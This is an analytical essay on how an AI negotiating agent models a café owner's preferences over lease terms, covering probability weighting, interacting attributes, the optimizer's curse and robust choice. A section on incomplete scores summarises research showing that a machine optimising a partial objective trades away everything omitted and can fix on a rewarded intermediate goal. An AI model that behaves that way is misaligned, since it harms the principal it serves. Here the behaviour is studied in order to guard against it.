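Many people treat a 10 per cent chance as if it were larger and a 90 per cent chance as if it were smaller. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe this with a *weighting function*. For a gamble between a better and a worse outcome, a chance *p* of the better one counts as

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

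A typical person facing gains has an estimated γ of 0.61, and so treats a 10 per cent chance as if it were about 19 per cent, a 50 per cent chance as about 42 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 71 per cent.

When the agent asks for a scaling constant, such a person answers with the probability whose weight equals the utility *u*, not with *u* itself. The table shows the results for four owners who weight probabilities this way and have the same constant for area and hours. The interaction is the coefficient of *ah*.

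| Owner | True constants | Her answers | True interaction | Interaction the agent infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First café owner | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Owner with the loan | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.50 | −0.86 |
| Owner with additive utility | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Owner with mild complements | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |

The agent infers a nonexistent interaction for the additive owner. It misses a real one for the owner with mild complements, because her two answers add up to 1. The direction of the error also depends on the number of issues. A person with additive utility over four equally important issues has a true constant of 0.25 for each, but would answer 0.18 each time. Her answers would add up to 0.72, so the agent would infer that the issues are complements, whereas it inferred substitutes for the additive owner with two issues.

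For the first café owner, weighting lowers the answers to 0.18, while the reference-point effect raises them to 0.4. To correct for bias, an agent therefore has to know which effect is influencing the person's answers and how strong it is in that person.

The same distortion affects the 50-50 test for additive independence. If an owner with additive utility and equal constants treats a half chance of the best lease as only a 42 per cent chance, she values the gamble on the best and worst leases at 0.42. She values the gamble on the two mixed leases at 0.5, because each is worth 0.5 to her. She therefore prefers the gamble on the mixed leases, and her agent wrongly concludes that area and hours are substitutes.

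The test for utility independence is more reliable. The first café owner's certainty equivalent for a 50-50 gamble between 60 and 140 square metres falls from 100 to about 94 whether the hours are short or long, so she still passes the test, as she should. An agent may therefore correctly conclude that the multiplicative form fits and still get its constants badly wrong.

### What the remedies can do

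Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way to keep probability weights out of the answers, in *Eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. In their *trade-off method*, the person compares two gambles with the same probabilities. Suppose a coin toss decides the café's floor area:

- 70 square metres on tails, or 90 on heads;
- 60 square metres on tails, or some larger area on heads.

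The agent asks what area on heads would make the second gamble as good as the first. The owner says 104. The agent then puts 104 in place of 90 in the first gamble and asks again, and she says 118. Let *w* be the weight she gives to heads. The two answers mean that

w[u(104) − u(90)] = (1 − w)[u(70) − u(60)],
w[u(118) − u(104)] = (1 − w)[u(70) − u(60)].

The right sides are equal, so the steps from 90 to 104 and from 104 to 118 add the same utility, whatever *w* is. The agent correctly infers that the owner's utility for area is a straight line. Someone who took the coin toss at face value would have said 100 and 110, which also gives a straight line. But from the single answer of 94 square metres, the agent would have inferred a curve.

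Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on money and on length of life. People were more averse to risk when the gambles were about length of life, but the method produced similar utility curves for both. The extra caution therefore seemed to come from how people treated the probabilities. The method requires a few more questions, and more complicated ones. Each question also builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects later answers.

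The same idea can fix the test for interactions. Suppose tails always brings the café owner the best lease, and heads brings short hours with either the largest or the smallest area. The agent asks what monthly rent reduction on tails would make up for getting the smallest area on heads, then repeats the question with long hours on heads. Without distortion she would say £200 and £600, which is what the extra area is worth to her with short and long hours. If she weights heads at 58 per cent and tails at 42, she says about £275 and £825. The distortion raises both amounts by the same proportion, so the second is still three times the first. An owner with additive utility would give the same amount both times.

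An agent can also ask the usual questions and correct the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, did this using typical values for probability weighting and for the extra weight of losses. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between certainty equivalents and probability equivalents. They recommend it when the analyst can't go back and discuss the inconsistencies with the person, as will often be the case for an AI agent. But a correction that works for the average person may overcorrect the answers of someone who doesn't distort probabilities. If such a person has additive utility, she correctly answers 0.5, but the agent changes this to 0.42 and wrongly infers that the issues are complements.

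Another approach is to accept contradictory answers instead of asking the person to reconsider them. Klein, Moskowitz and colleagues (1985), in *Simplified Assessment of Single and Multi-Attribute Utility Functions*, use linear programming to find the scaling constants of a multilinear function that contradict a person's paired comparisons as little as possible. This avoids some of the independence tests. They also mention an experiment in which different ways of eliciting the constants of additive functions gave different values.

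Fitting works well for random slips but can go wrong when the errors are systematic. For example, the owner whose interaction *c* lies between 0 and 0.5 prefers the balanced lease to the lopsided one, so *c* is at least 0.25. She also prefers the largest shop with the worst hours to a 40 per cent chance of the best lease, which seems to mean that *c* is at most 0.2. If the agent looks for the value that violates her answers by the least total utility, it gets *c* = 0.2 and picks the lopsided lease, although she said she prefers the balanced one. But if she treats a 40 per cent chance as 37 per cent, the second answer only means that *c* is at most 0.26. The two answers are then consistent, and the agent should pick the balanced lease.

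When the choice is between leases whose terms are certain, the agent should usually trust a person's answer about such leases over a conflicting answer about a gamble.

### Do people satisfy the independence conditions?

Researchers have tested utility independence most often in health, where the two issues are how long a person lives and how healthy they are. *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival Duration and Health Quality* (Miyamoto and Eraker, 1988) tested whether people's attitudes to gambles over years of life depended on their state of health. Their attitudes generally did not, which supports utility independence.

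It can fail when health is very poor. Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes toward Quality of Survival*, found that many people wanted to live in a severely impaired state only up to some length of time, after which they would rather die. Longer life is better in good health but becomes worse past that point in very bad health, a reversal like the terrace's. A multiplicative function that fits most of a person's preferences may therefore mislead an agent about the worst combinations.

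Additive independence does worse, as Fishburn suspected when he described the gamble over two years' income. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) had people choose between lotteries over payments at different dates. On the whole, participants avoided lotteries that would pay either well at both dates or badly at both, so their utility for income at two dates was not additive. An agent that sees the same pattern in one principal still has to find out whether she dislikes the combination or merely undervalues a 50% chance of the best result.

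These experiments concern years of life and payments of money. Keeney's interviews suggest that whether independence holds varies more for negotiable terms. The preferences of the nurse who ordered blood passed his tests for independence, but the fishermen's trade-off between income and crowding failed them. Neither case was a random sample, so an agent has little basis for assuming independence without asking.

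### The Health Utilities Index

The *Health Utilities Index*, which doctors and economists use to put a number on states of health, is an example of a multiplicative function that researchers estimated from a survey and then checked. Its third version describes health by eight attributes with five or six levels each, which makes 972,000 possible states. Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002), in *Multiattribute and Single-Attribute Utility Functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 System*, estimated the function from the answers of people in Hamilton, Ontario, who rated states on a scale like a thermometer and also compared some of them with gambles.

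The resulting formula is

u = 1.371 × b₁b₂ … b₈ − 0.371,

where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Each *b* is 1 if the person has no problem with that attribute, and lower the worse the problem is:

| Attribute | *b* at the worst level | Utility if this is the only problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Hearing | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Speech | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Walking | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Use of hands | 0.56 | 0.40 |
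| Emotion | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Thinking and memory | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Pain | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The interaction is large. The worst pain alone lowers utility by 0.62, and being completely unable to walk lowers it by 0.58. Adding these losses would give a utility of −0.19, worse than death, but the formula gives 0.07 for both. Relief from the pain is worth 0.62 to somebody who can walk and 0.36 to somebody who can't, so freedom from pain and the ability to walk are complements in the same sense as floor area and hours. With every attribute at its worst, utility is −0.36.

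Analysts who work with this index usually start from full health and ask what each problem takes away, which gives an interaction constant K of about −0.99. Starting from the worst state and asking what each ability adds, as with the café, gives a K of about 113 for the same preferences. An agent that borrows constants from a published study has to check whether the study started from the best or the worst state.

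To test the formula, Feeny and colleagues had a separate group value 73 states directly. The *intraclass correlation* between the formula's predictions and the group's average answers was 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of scores are identical. This is good evidence that a multiplicative function can predict average answers for states the first group never valued. But both groups answered questions about gambles, so if they distorted probabilities in the same way, that would not have lowered the correlation. The 73 states also ranged from mild to terrible, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

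An agent needs the utilities of the person it represents, not an average across people. In *Comparing Directly Measured Standard Gamble Scores to HUI2 and HUI3 Utility Scores* (2004), Feeny, Furlong and colleagues compared scores from the Health Utilities Index with the utilities individuals gave for their own health. They concluded that the index's formula was useful for comparing groups but a poor substitute for asking an individual. Likewise, a function estimated from many café owners might be a sensible starting point for the agent, but this owner's answers should be able to overrule it.

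Other health researchers use additive functions. Prevolnik Rupel and Ogorevc (2021) valued children's health in Slovenia with the EQ-5D-Y, a questionnaire on five attributes. Their survey presented 150 pairs of states, enough to estimate 40 interactions, but their final function is a plain sum. It subtracts 0.463 for the worst level of pain and 0.305 for the worst level of mobility, whatever else is wrong with the child. The researchers discarded 202 responses from people who answered too fast or picked the plainly worse state in at least two of three check questions. An agent with a single principal can't exclude her for answering carelessly, but it can include a few such checks and ask again later.

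### How well would the principal do alone?

An agent with an imperfect model of a person's preferences may still be better than no agent. To judge that, we need to know how well people satisfy their own preferences when they negotiate for themselves.

Issues in a job offer may interact. Extra holiday, for example, may be worth more to someone who can afford to travel. Hale, Kim and Gratch (2022) studied such interactions in *Preference Interdependencies in a Multi-Issue Salary Negotiation*. A later study by Hale and two colleagues, *Risk Aversion and Demographic Factors Affect Preference Elicitation and Outcomes*, found that risk-averse people stated weaker preferences for salary. They may care less about salary, but they may also be confusing how much they want it with how much they fear ending up without an agreement.

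Suppose a job applicant gives salary a weight of 0.7 and holiday a weight of 0.3, but she is afraid of losing the offer and tells her agent that they matter equally. One package scores 0.8 on salary and 0.3 on holiday, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. The first is worth 0.65 to her and the second 0.52, but her agent scores them at 0.55 and 0.60 and takes the second. If the agent also knows that she dislikes risk and settles early for that reason, it counts her fear twice, because the fear has already changed the weights she stated. According to the study, because risk aversion is more common among women and minorities, a procedure can be "provably" fair according to the stated preferences and still leave these groups with lower pay.

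People also struggle to keep track of several issues. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a flat rental as the tenant, with GPT-4 as the landlord. Each person took part in separate negotiations over one, three, five and seven issues, in varying order. Every issue had seven options, and a table always on screen showed how many points each option was worth to the tenant. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $30.

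The tenants' points, as a share of the maximum, stayed about the same from one issue to three, then fell by about one standard deviation from three to five and by about the same amount from five to seven. Tenants also returned to earlier proposals more often and felt less confident. The combined points of tenant and landlord did not change significantly with the number of issues, which suggests that the points tenants lost went mainly to the AI landlord. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai call the drop a cliff after three issues, but they didn't test four, so it could begin anywhere between three and five.

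The participants then negotiated again with a display that used the landlord's offers to estimate which options the landlord would accept. Their points no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. Agreements on seven issues were 12.4 points closer to the best possible combinations than without the display, while agreements on a single issue were 0.09 points closer. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because everyone had already completed four negotiations before using the display. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people couldn't unlearn what the display had shown them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the display made the conversations shorter or longer.

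The landlord's behaviour may matter too. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's landlord always followed the same instructions, but in experiments at a Canadian university, *Human-Agent Negotiations* found that the effect of the number of issues depended on the strategy the software used against people. People can also misread the other side. In *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating*, Johnson, Roediger and colleagues (2019) found that students failed to draw out useful information about their opponent's preferences, or to use it once they had it.

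The rental study lowers the standard an agent has to meet, because it shows that principals make mistakes too. A café owner who negotiates seven terms by herself is likely to give something away, and an agent that tracks all seven could do better even if its weights are slightly off. But the tenants were given their preferences in a table, and all the issues counted equally and none interacted. In a real lease, the owner would have to work out her preferences as well as keep track of the offers. But she might also spot a bad combination of terms, which the tenants had no chance to do. The display wouldn't have helped her with that, since it estimates each issue separately.

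## What do model errors cost when an agent bargains?

An error in the agent's model costs the café owner something only if it changes the lease she ends up with. Suppose her utility is 0.25a + 0.25h + 0.5ah, as before, but her agent scores leases with the equal-weight sum 0.5a + 0.5h. The score exceeds her utility by

0.25a(1 − h) + 0.25h(1 − a).

The agent overrates almost every lease the landlord might propose. The error is zero for the best and worst leases and largest, at 0.25, when one issue is at its best and the other at its worst.

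### Accepting, refusing and waiting

As before, the agent picks the lopsided lease (1, 0.1) over the balanced one (0.5, 0.5) because it scores the lopsided lease at 0.55, when its true utility is 0.325. At £8 for each 0.01 of utility, this choice costs the owner £40 a month.

Suppose her present landlord offers to repaint, which raises the value of staying from 0.3 to 0.35. The lopsided lease is then worse for her than no deal, but the agent still signs it. Scoring her present premises with the same formula wouldn't help much. If they have a = h = 0.475, they are worth 0.35 to her, but the agent scores them at 0.475, which is still less than the 0.55 it gives the lease.

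For the owner with the loan, whose utility is 0.75a + 0.75h − 0.5ah, the same sum is too low by the same amounts. A large shop with the worst hours is worth 0.75 to her. If staying put is worth 0.6, she should take the shop, but the agent scores it at 0.5 and rejects it. An agent that ignores an interaction therefore tends to accept bad deals when the issues are complements and refuse good ones when they are substitutes.

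The error also affects how long the agent holds out. Suppose the landlord has offered the balanced lease, and refusing it leads to either the best lease or the worst. The first owner should refuse if the chance of the best lease is above 37.5 per cent, but her agent refuses only if it is above 50 per cent. If the chance is 45 per cent, the agent accepts a lease worth 0.375 to her when refusing is worth 0.45, which costs her £60 a month on average.

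If she can stay where she is when the talks fail, the gap between the two thresholds is even wider. Waiting for a chance *p* of the best lease is then worth *p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). She should wait if *p* is above about 4 per cent, but the agent won't wait unless *p* is above 23 per cent. An agent for the owner with the loan takes too much risk instead. The balanced lease is worth 0.625 to her, but the agent gives it up for any chance of the best lease above 50 per cent.

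### A sum for the terrace

In the terrace example, an analyst could look for the sum that fits the four utilities best. The one with the smallest squared errors is 0.25 + 0.1T + 0.5E, where T and E are 1 if the lease includes a terrace or evening opening:

| Lease | True utility | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Terrace only | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Evening opening only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
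| Both | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The additive model explains 74 per cent of the variation in her utilities, but it wrongly ranks the terrace with early closing above the plain lease. If her reservation value is 0.3, the agent accepts the terrace with early closing, which she would refuse, and rejects the plain lease, which she would accept.

### The case for simple sums

These examples were chosen to make sums look bad, but the sum fits well over the whole range of possible leases. If every area and every opening time in that range is equally likely, 0.5a + 0.5h accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in the first owner's utility.

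Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that errors in a model's weights often change its scores very little, drawing on studies in which people predict outcomes from several measurements. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) reviews their argument and similar ones. If two attributes are uncorrelated and one should have three times the weight of the other, a score with equal weights has a correlation of 0.89 with the correct score. At five to one, the correlation is 0.83. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that as the number of positively correlated attributes grows, almost any two sets of positive weights lead to nearly the same scores.

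Dawes argues in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models with random weights predict better than human judges. But an analyst must first code each measurement so that a higher number always indicates a better outcome. Nobody can code the terrace that way, because whether it is good depends on the hours.

An agent has to choose offers, so simulated choices are better evidence than tests of prediction. Stewart (1996) simulated people using additive value functions to help them choose among options, none of which was better than another on every criterion. He tested the effect of leaving out criteria or using ones that overlapped. However, the simulated people's underlying preferences were additive for some ideal list of criteria, so the study can't directly show how well a sum serves someone like the café owner. From an earlier simulation, Stewart (1993)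 concluded that a model needs to represent curvature in the value function, which he represented with joined straight lines. An agent can do this for each issue while keeping the model additive.

Adding terms to the model can also introduce errors. *Expressiveness and robustness measures* finds that expressiveness and robustness conflict when an analyst infers an additive value function from a person's comparisons. A more flexible function can fit more of what people want, but more versions of it fit the same few answers, and those versions may recommend different options. An interaction inferred from one careless answer can do as much harm as leaving out a real one. If the owner's preferences were additive and her agent used the original café formula, it would choose the balanced lease and lose 0.05, the same loss as from the opposite mistake.

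### Why efficient deals are different

The high correlations depend on including many offers that nobody would choose. Everyone prefers a large shop with long hours to a small shop with short ones, and any positive weights will rank them correctly. McClelland points out that a decision is difficult only when a gain on one attribute means a loss on another, so attributes are negatively correlated among the options worth considering. He estimates that with two attributes this correlation typically lies between −0.7 and −1.0.

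Bargaining pushes the parties towards such options. If the landlord could give the owner more area without giving up anything, he would probably have done so early on. Suppose the leases he is still willing to sign are those with a + h = 1. The equal-weight sum is 0.5 for each of them, but her utility ranges from 0.25 at either end to 0.375 in the middle. The sum therefore accounts for none of the variation in her utility among these leases, although it accounted for 96 per cent over the full range of leases.

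The cost of this error depends on the shape of the set. If the landlord trades area for hours at a slightly different fixed rate, so that a + 1.1h = 1.1, the agent goes to the end of the line and takes the largest area with h = 0.09. That lease is worth 0.32 to her. The best one on the line, at about a = 0.57 and h = 0.48, is worth 0.40, or about £65 a month more. If the limit is instead a quarter-circle, a² + h² = 1, she gives up little area for the first gains in hours and more for each further gain. The agent then chooses a = h = 0.71, which is the best lease for her, although the agent still misjudges its value.

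McClelland uses the same quarter-circle to show how much utility is lost through wrong weights when utility really is additive. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights lead to a choice with 90 per cent of the best possible utility. Reversing the weights loses 40 per cent. However, if the true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 95 per cent. He concludes that getting the order of the weights right may be nearly enough. This doesn't help the café owner, because area and hours matter equally to her and a ranking of issues doesn't capture how they interact.

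Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, tested how different weights changed the ranking of 24 cars. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored the cars on 11 attributes, some of which conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration. Under the club's weights, a Volvo 164E came first with 68 points. Under equal weights, the winner was a BMW 530i, which scored 59 points under the club's weights, 13 per cent less than the Volvo. When Newman weighted the attributes by their rank in importance, the Volvo won again. His general formula includes a term for interactions between attributes, but he says that most practical problems don't need it, and he doesn't test this on the cars.

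Some efficient leases can never rank first under a weighted sum of straight-line scores. Suppose the landlord offers a balanced lease (0.5, 0.5) and two lopsided ones, (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Whatever weights the agent uses, the balanced lease scores 0.5 and at least one lopsided lease scores 0.55 or more, even though the balanced lease is the best of the three for the owner. Curved scores, such as the earlier logarithms, can fix this. McClelland describes a set of 80 kinds of police ammunition in which only three could rank first, whatever the weights.

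### The optimizer's curse

Even if an agent's scores are right on average, the offer it picks will tend to be worse than its score suggests, because a high score can reflect either a good offer or an error that raised the score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for decision analysts, whose recommended projects tend to return less than they predicted.

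When the agent picks the offer with the highest score, that score is on average at least as high as the offer's true value. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best offer, which is right on average. So on average the highest score is at least as high as the best offer's true value, and no offer the agent might choose is worth more than that.

How much the agent overrates its highest-scoring offer depends on how many offers it compares. If all the offers are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 3 offers is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average is 1.54 for 10 offers, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000.

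Errors in ranking equally good leases do no harm by themselves, but they do when the agent compares the top-scoring lease with another option. Suppose ten leases are each worth 0.33 to the owner, her present premises are worth 0.35, and the agent's errors in scoring the leases have a standard deviation of 0.05. The top score will average 0.33 + 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.41, so the agent will usually sign a lease when she should stay.

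Luck matters less when some offers are clearly better than others. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation, the winner is overrated by 0.54 and is the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. A simulation error led the original article to report overrating of only 0.22 and 0.05, so overrating declines more slowly as the gap widens than the article suggested.

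Correlation between the errors also reduces the effect. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all offers share and a part of its own. The shared part changes every score by the same amount and doesn't affect which offer wins, so the average overrating shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, to 0.77 standard deviations for 10 offers and 1.25 for 100. The proof above doesn't require independent errors, so correlation doesn't turn the average overrating into underrating.

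Errors in a preference model are usually correlated, since one wrong constant affects the estimate for every lease. Comparing 64, 65 and 66 hours a week therefore doesn't give an agent three separate chances to be wrong. But the error that the estimates share doesn't average out for a single principal. The café agent's sum is too high for nearly every lease, and comparing fewer leases won't correct that.

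### When the landlord chooses the offers

Which errors matter also depends on the landlord. Suppose he has plenty of floor space but wants the building quiet in the evening. He notices that the agent always trades an hour for the same amount of floor area, whatever the current hours are. He can then replace the balanced lease with one for the largest shop and the shortest hours, and the agent will still score it 0.5. The owner's utility, however, falls from 0.375 to 0.25, which costs her £100 a month.

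The landlord can also charge extra rent for this lease. The agent estimates that the lease is worth 0.15 more than staying put, so at £800 a month per unit of utility it would agree to pay an extra £120 a month. The lease was already £80 a month worse for the tenant than staying, so she would end up £200 a month worse off than if she had never sent an agent. The landlord only has to propose terms that suit him and see what the agent accepts, even if he doesn't know what she wants or intend to mislead anyone.

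A similar problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) explains that a bidder has to distinguish what an item is worth given what she knows now from what it is worth if she wins, since winning suggests that others valued it less. A large shop with short hours may be available because other cafés have turned it down. In that case, the offer is evidence that such premises perform poorly, and the agent should lower its estimate. It should be equally wary if the landlord readily concedes one term but resists conceding another. If he has no reason to prefer the leases that the agent overrates, the agent learns nothing about its errors from his proposing one.

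### Issues left out of the score

Errors in interactions and weights concern issues the agent knows about, but the owner may also forget to mention an issue. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine pursues a score that covers only some of the attributes its owner cares about. In the paper's model, the owner always benefits from more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

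They first prove that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If any of an omitted attribute remained, the machine could trade it for more of something the score includes. For the café owner, the omitted issue might be who pays for repairs. If the landlord will add floor space for each repair duty she takes on, her agent keeps trading until she is responsible for all repairs.

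Their main theorem is about when full optimisation of an incomplete score can leave the principal at or below any given level of utility, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens for every incomplete score if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good for her form a *compact* set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The condition can hold even if her utility is additive, with diminishing returns on each attribute, so the damage doesn't depend on interactions between attributes.

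Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. Total utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens in the example whichever two attributes they score.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fit a lease poorly. The law, or what landlords usually ask for, limits how bad most terms can get for the owner, so the loss is limited too. An uncapped promise to pay for damage to the building comes closer to what the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the landlord wants what the agent is giving away, and that more of each attribute is always better, so it doesn't cover reversals such as the terrace.

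One remedy in the paper is to hold everything outside the score constant. The owner could tell her agent to keep any term she hasn't mentioned as it is in the landlord's standard lease. Gains in the score are then real gains, provided that the score is her utility with the omitted issues fixed at those levels. When issues interact, the right score depends on those levels. If hours are omitted, for example, the right score for area is 0.25a when hours stay at their worst and 0.25 + 0.75a when they stay at their best.

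The other remedy is to let her revise the score as the talks go on. This works only if the machine never wastes what it takes from omitted attributes, an assumption Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call efficiency. Small steps towards the attributes she currently cares about most are then sure to help, so long as she updates the score often enough. Without efficiency, she can rule out a loss only by switching the machine off at once.

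*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares omitted goals with gaps in contracts. People leave gaps because writing down every possibility is impractical, and they expect to renegotiate or have a court fill them. An agent has no comparable way to fill gaps in its score unless somebody builds one.

Later work shows that a score can also fail by giving a small reward to the wrong thing. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one. After reaching the final goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the score gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the machine earns more reward on average by staying there for good. Similarly, the café owner wants long hours because they bring customers, but an agent that treats long hours as an end in themselves might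 pay for hours when nobody is in the street. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to limit how hard a machine optimises an imperfect score.

### The same score sheet in human hands

Much of this would happen to a human negotiator too. A broker who followed the equal-weight sum exactly would choose the lopsided lease, misjudge when to wait and accept a terrace with early closing. The optimizer's curse applies to anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, and Smith and Winkler wrote about it for human executives.

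Searching widely makes the curse worse, but only slowly. A broker who compares ten leases will overrate the chosen one by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and a program that compares a thousand will overrate its choice by 3.24, so a hundred times as many offers roughly doubles the error. Wide search does more harm when the model omits issues. If it omits repair duties, a broker would trade away only those that happened to come up, but a program that tries every clause would trade away all those the landlord would pay for. When the possible deals lie along a straight line, the program will also pick an end every time, while a person who stops at the first acceptable lease may land in the middle by luck.

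The remaining difference is that a human negotiator may doubt the score. A broker who sees "terrace" and "closes at five" in the same lease may realise that one term changes the value of the other, and disregard the score sheet. An agent that only maximises the sum won't do this, although its designer can program it to check for such cases.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a form of doubt that software can apply consistently. The agent moves each score towards what it would have expected before scoring the offer, and moves the less reliable scores further. If true utilities have mean *m* and variance τ², and the score *V* has an error with variance σ², the adjusted score is

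m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the agent expects leases to be worth 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its score has an error of 0.05 for the balanced lease and 0.2 for the lopsided one. Adjusting for these errors lowers the balanced lease from 0.50 to 0.48 and the lopsided one from 0.55 to 0.43, so the agent correctly chooses the balanced lease. If the errors had been equal, the lopsided lease would still have scored higher. The adjustment helps the agent choose between offers only if it knows where its model is weak. Even then, the lopsided lease stays above the reservation value of 0.35.

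No single correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared methods for estimating the value of the winning version in online experiments. The raw estimate worked best when the versions differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with the rest. The paper also distinguishes estimating the winner's value from picking the right winner. An agent has to estimate an offer's value when it compares that offer with no deal, and pick the best offer when it compares several.

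### Choosing for several utility functions at once

The agent can keep a set of plausible utility functions instead of correcting one score, and choose an offer that does tolerably well under all of them. Minimax regret is one rule for choosing such an offer, but it ranked the lopsided and balanced leases equally when the interaction *c* could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

A different robust rule can lead the agent to the right decision without knowing *c*. If the agent accepts only leases that beat the reservation value of 0.35 for every plausible *c*, it rejects the lopsided lease, which could be worth as little as 0.325, and accepts the balanced one, which is worth at least 0.375.

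The agent can also check whether its uncertainty could change its choice. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), which is about planning deliveries, points out that an error that raises the cost of every plan equally can't change which plan is cheapest, while a smaller error that favours a close rival can be expensive. A choice is safe if its lead over each alternative is larger than any reduction the unknown quantity could cause. At *c* = 0 the lopsided lease leads by 0.05, but raising *c* to 0.5 shifts the comparison by 0.1, so the choice isn't safe. The earlier variant with 57 hours a week passes because it leads by 0.15 and the shift is only 0.05. This test only compares offers, so the agent must still check the winner against the value of no deal.

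Robust choice protects her only against errors that the set includes. Suppose the agent is unsure of the weights but certain that utility is additive, with a weight on area anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The lopsided lease then scores between 0.37 and 0.73, always above 0.35, and it also has the smaller maximum regret. The agent would treat it as the safe choice, although it is worth 0.325 to her. Rules for choosing on limited information can leave out the same kind of error. For instance, Sarabando and Dias (2009) propose rules for when an analyst knows only the order of the weights and of the options on each criterion, but they assume an additive model throughout.

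Making the set larger can also hurt her, because the agent may refuse a good lease. If *c* could be as high as 0.8, the balanced lease, whose utility is 0.5 − 0.25*c*, might be worth only 0.3. An agent that insists on beating 0.35 in every case would then refuse both leases and leave her where she is. If *c* were actually 0, she would have lost a lease worth 0.55. An agent that allows for any possible harm from issues nobody mentioned can never sign anything, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal can avoid all risk only by switching the machine off.

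The remedy is therefore most useful when the owner has already said which issues interact and in which direction, but not how strongly. For issues she hasn't mentioned, her agent does better to keep the landlord's standard terms and ask her before changing them.

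## How well do human representatives carry a principal's preferences?

A café owner who doesn't trust software with her lease might hire a broker instead. He would also have to work out from what she tells him how good each possible offer would be for her, and he could get this wrong before the talks begin. An AI agent that misjudges some offers may still be worth using if a broker would misjudge more of them.

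The most detailed evidence on human representatives comes from Inspire, an online system for teaching and studying negotiation. Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2018), in *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems*, describe a case that students negotiated there in several rounds between 2015 and 2017. A musician and an entertainment company want to sign a contract, and each sends a representative to settle four issues:

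| Issue | Options |
|---|---|
| Promotional concerts a year | 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| New songs a year | 11, 12, 13, 14 or 15 |
| Royalties on CDs | 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 per cent |
| Signing bonus | $125,000, $150,000 or $200,000 |

This makes 240 possible contracts. Each representative read a private description of the principal's preferences, partly in words (one issue might be "nearly as important as" another) and partly in pictures. The pictures were circles in 2015, with larger circles for more important issues or better options, and bars in 2016. The representative then divided 100 points among the issues and gave each option points, from 0 for the worst to the issue's full points for the best. Inspire scored an offer by adding up the points for its options.

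The principals existed only on paper, so the researchers worked out the correct points by measuring the circles and bars. The students came from eight countries, and both their results and their effort counted towards a course grade. To compare circles with bars, the researchers used only the musician's side, where the written description was the same in both years. They had usable records for 174 of the musician's representatives in 2015 and 161 in 2016.

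### Two measures of accuracy

A score sheet for this contract contains five rankings: one of the issues by weight, and one of the options within each issue. The first measure is the share of these rankings that match the principal's. The second adds up the errors in points:

error = Σ |wⱼ − w′ⱼ| + Σ wⱼ Σ |vⱼₖ − v′ⱼₖ|.

Here wⱼ is the principal's weight for issue j, and vⱼₖ is the value of option k as a share of that weight. The primes mark the representative's figures. Because the second term uses shares, it doesn't count an error in the weight twice.

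Suppose a café owner whose preferences really are additive has these points in mind, and her broker writes down his own version:

| | Owner | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 0 | 0 |
| 100 m² | 30 | 25 |
| 140 m² | 60 | 50 |
| 45 hours a week | 0 | 0 |
| 65 hours a week | 20 | 40 |
| 85 hours a week | 40 | 50 |

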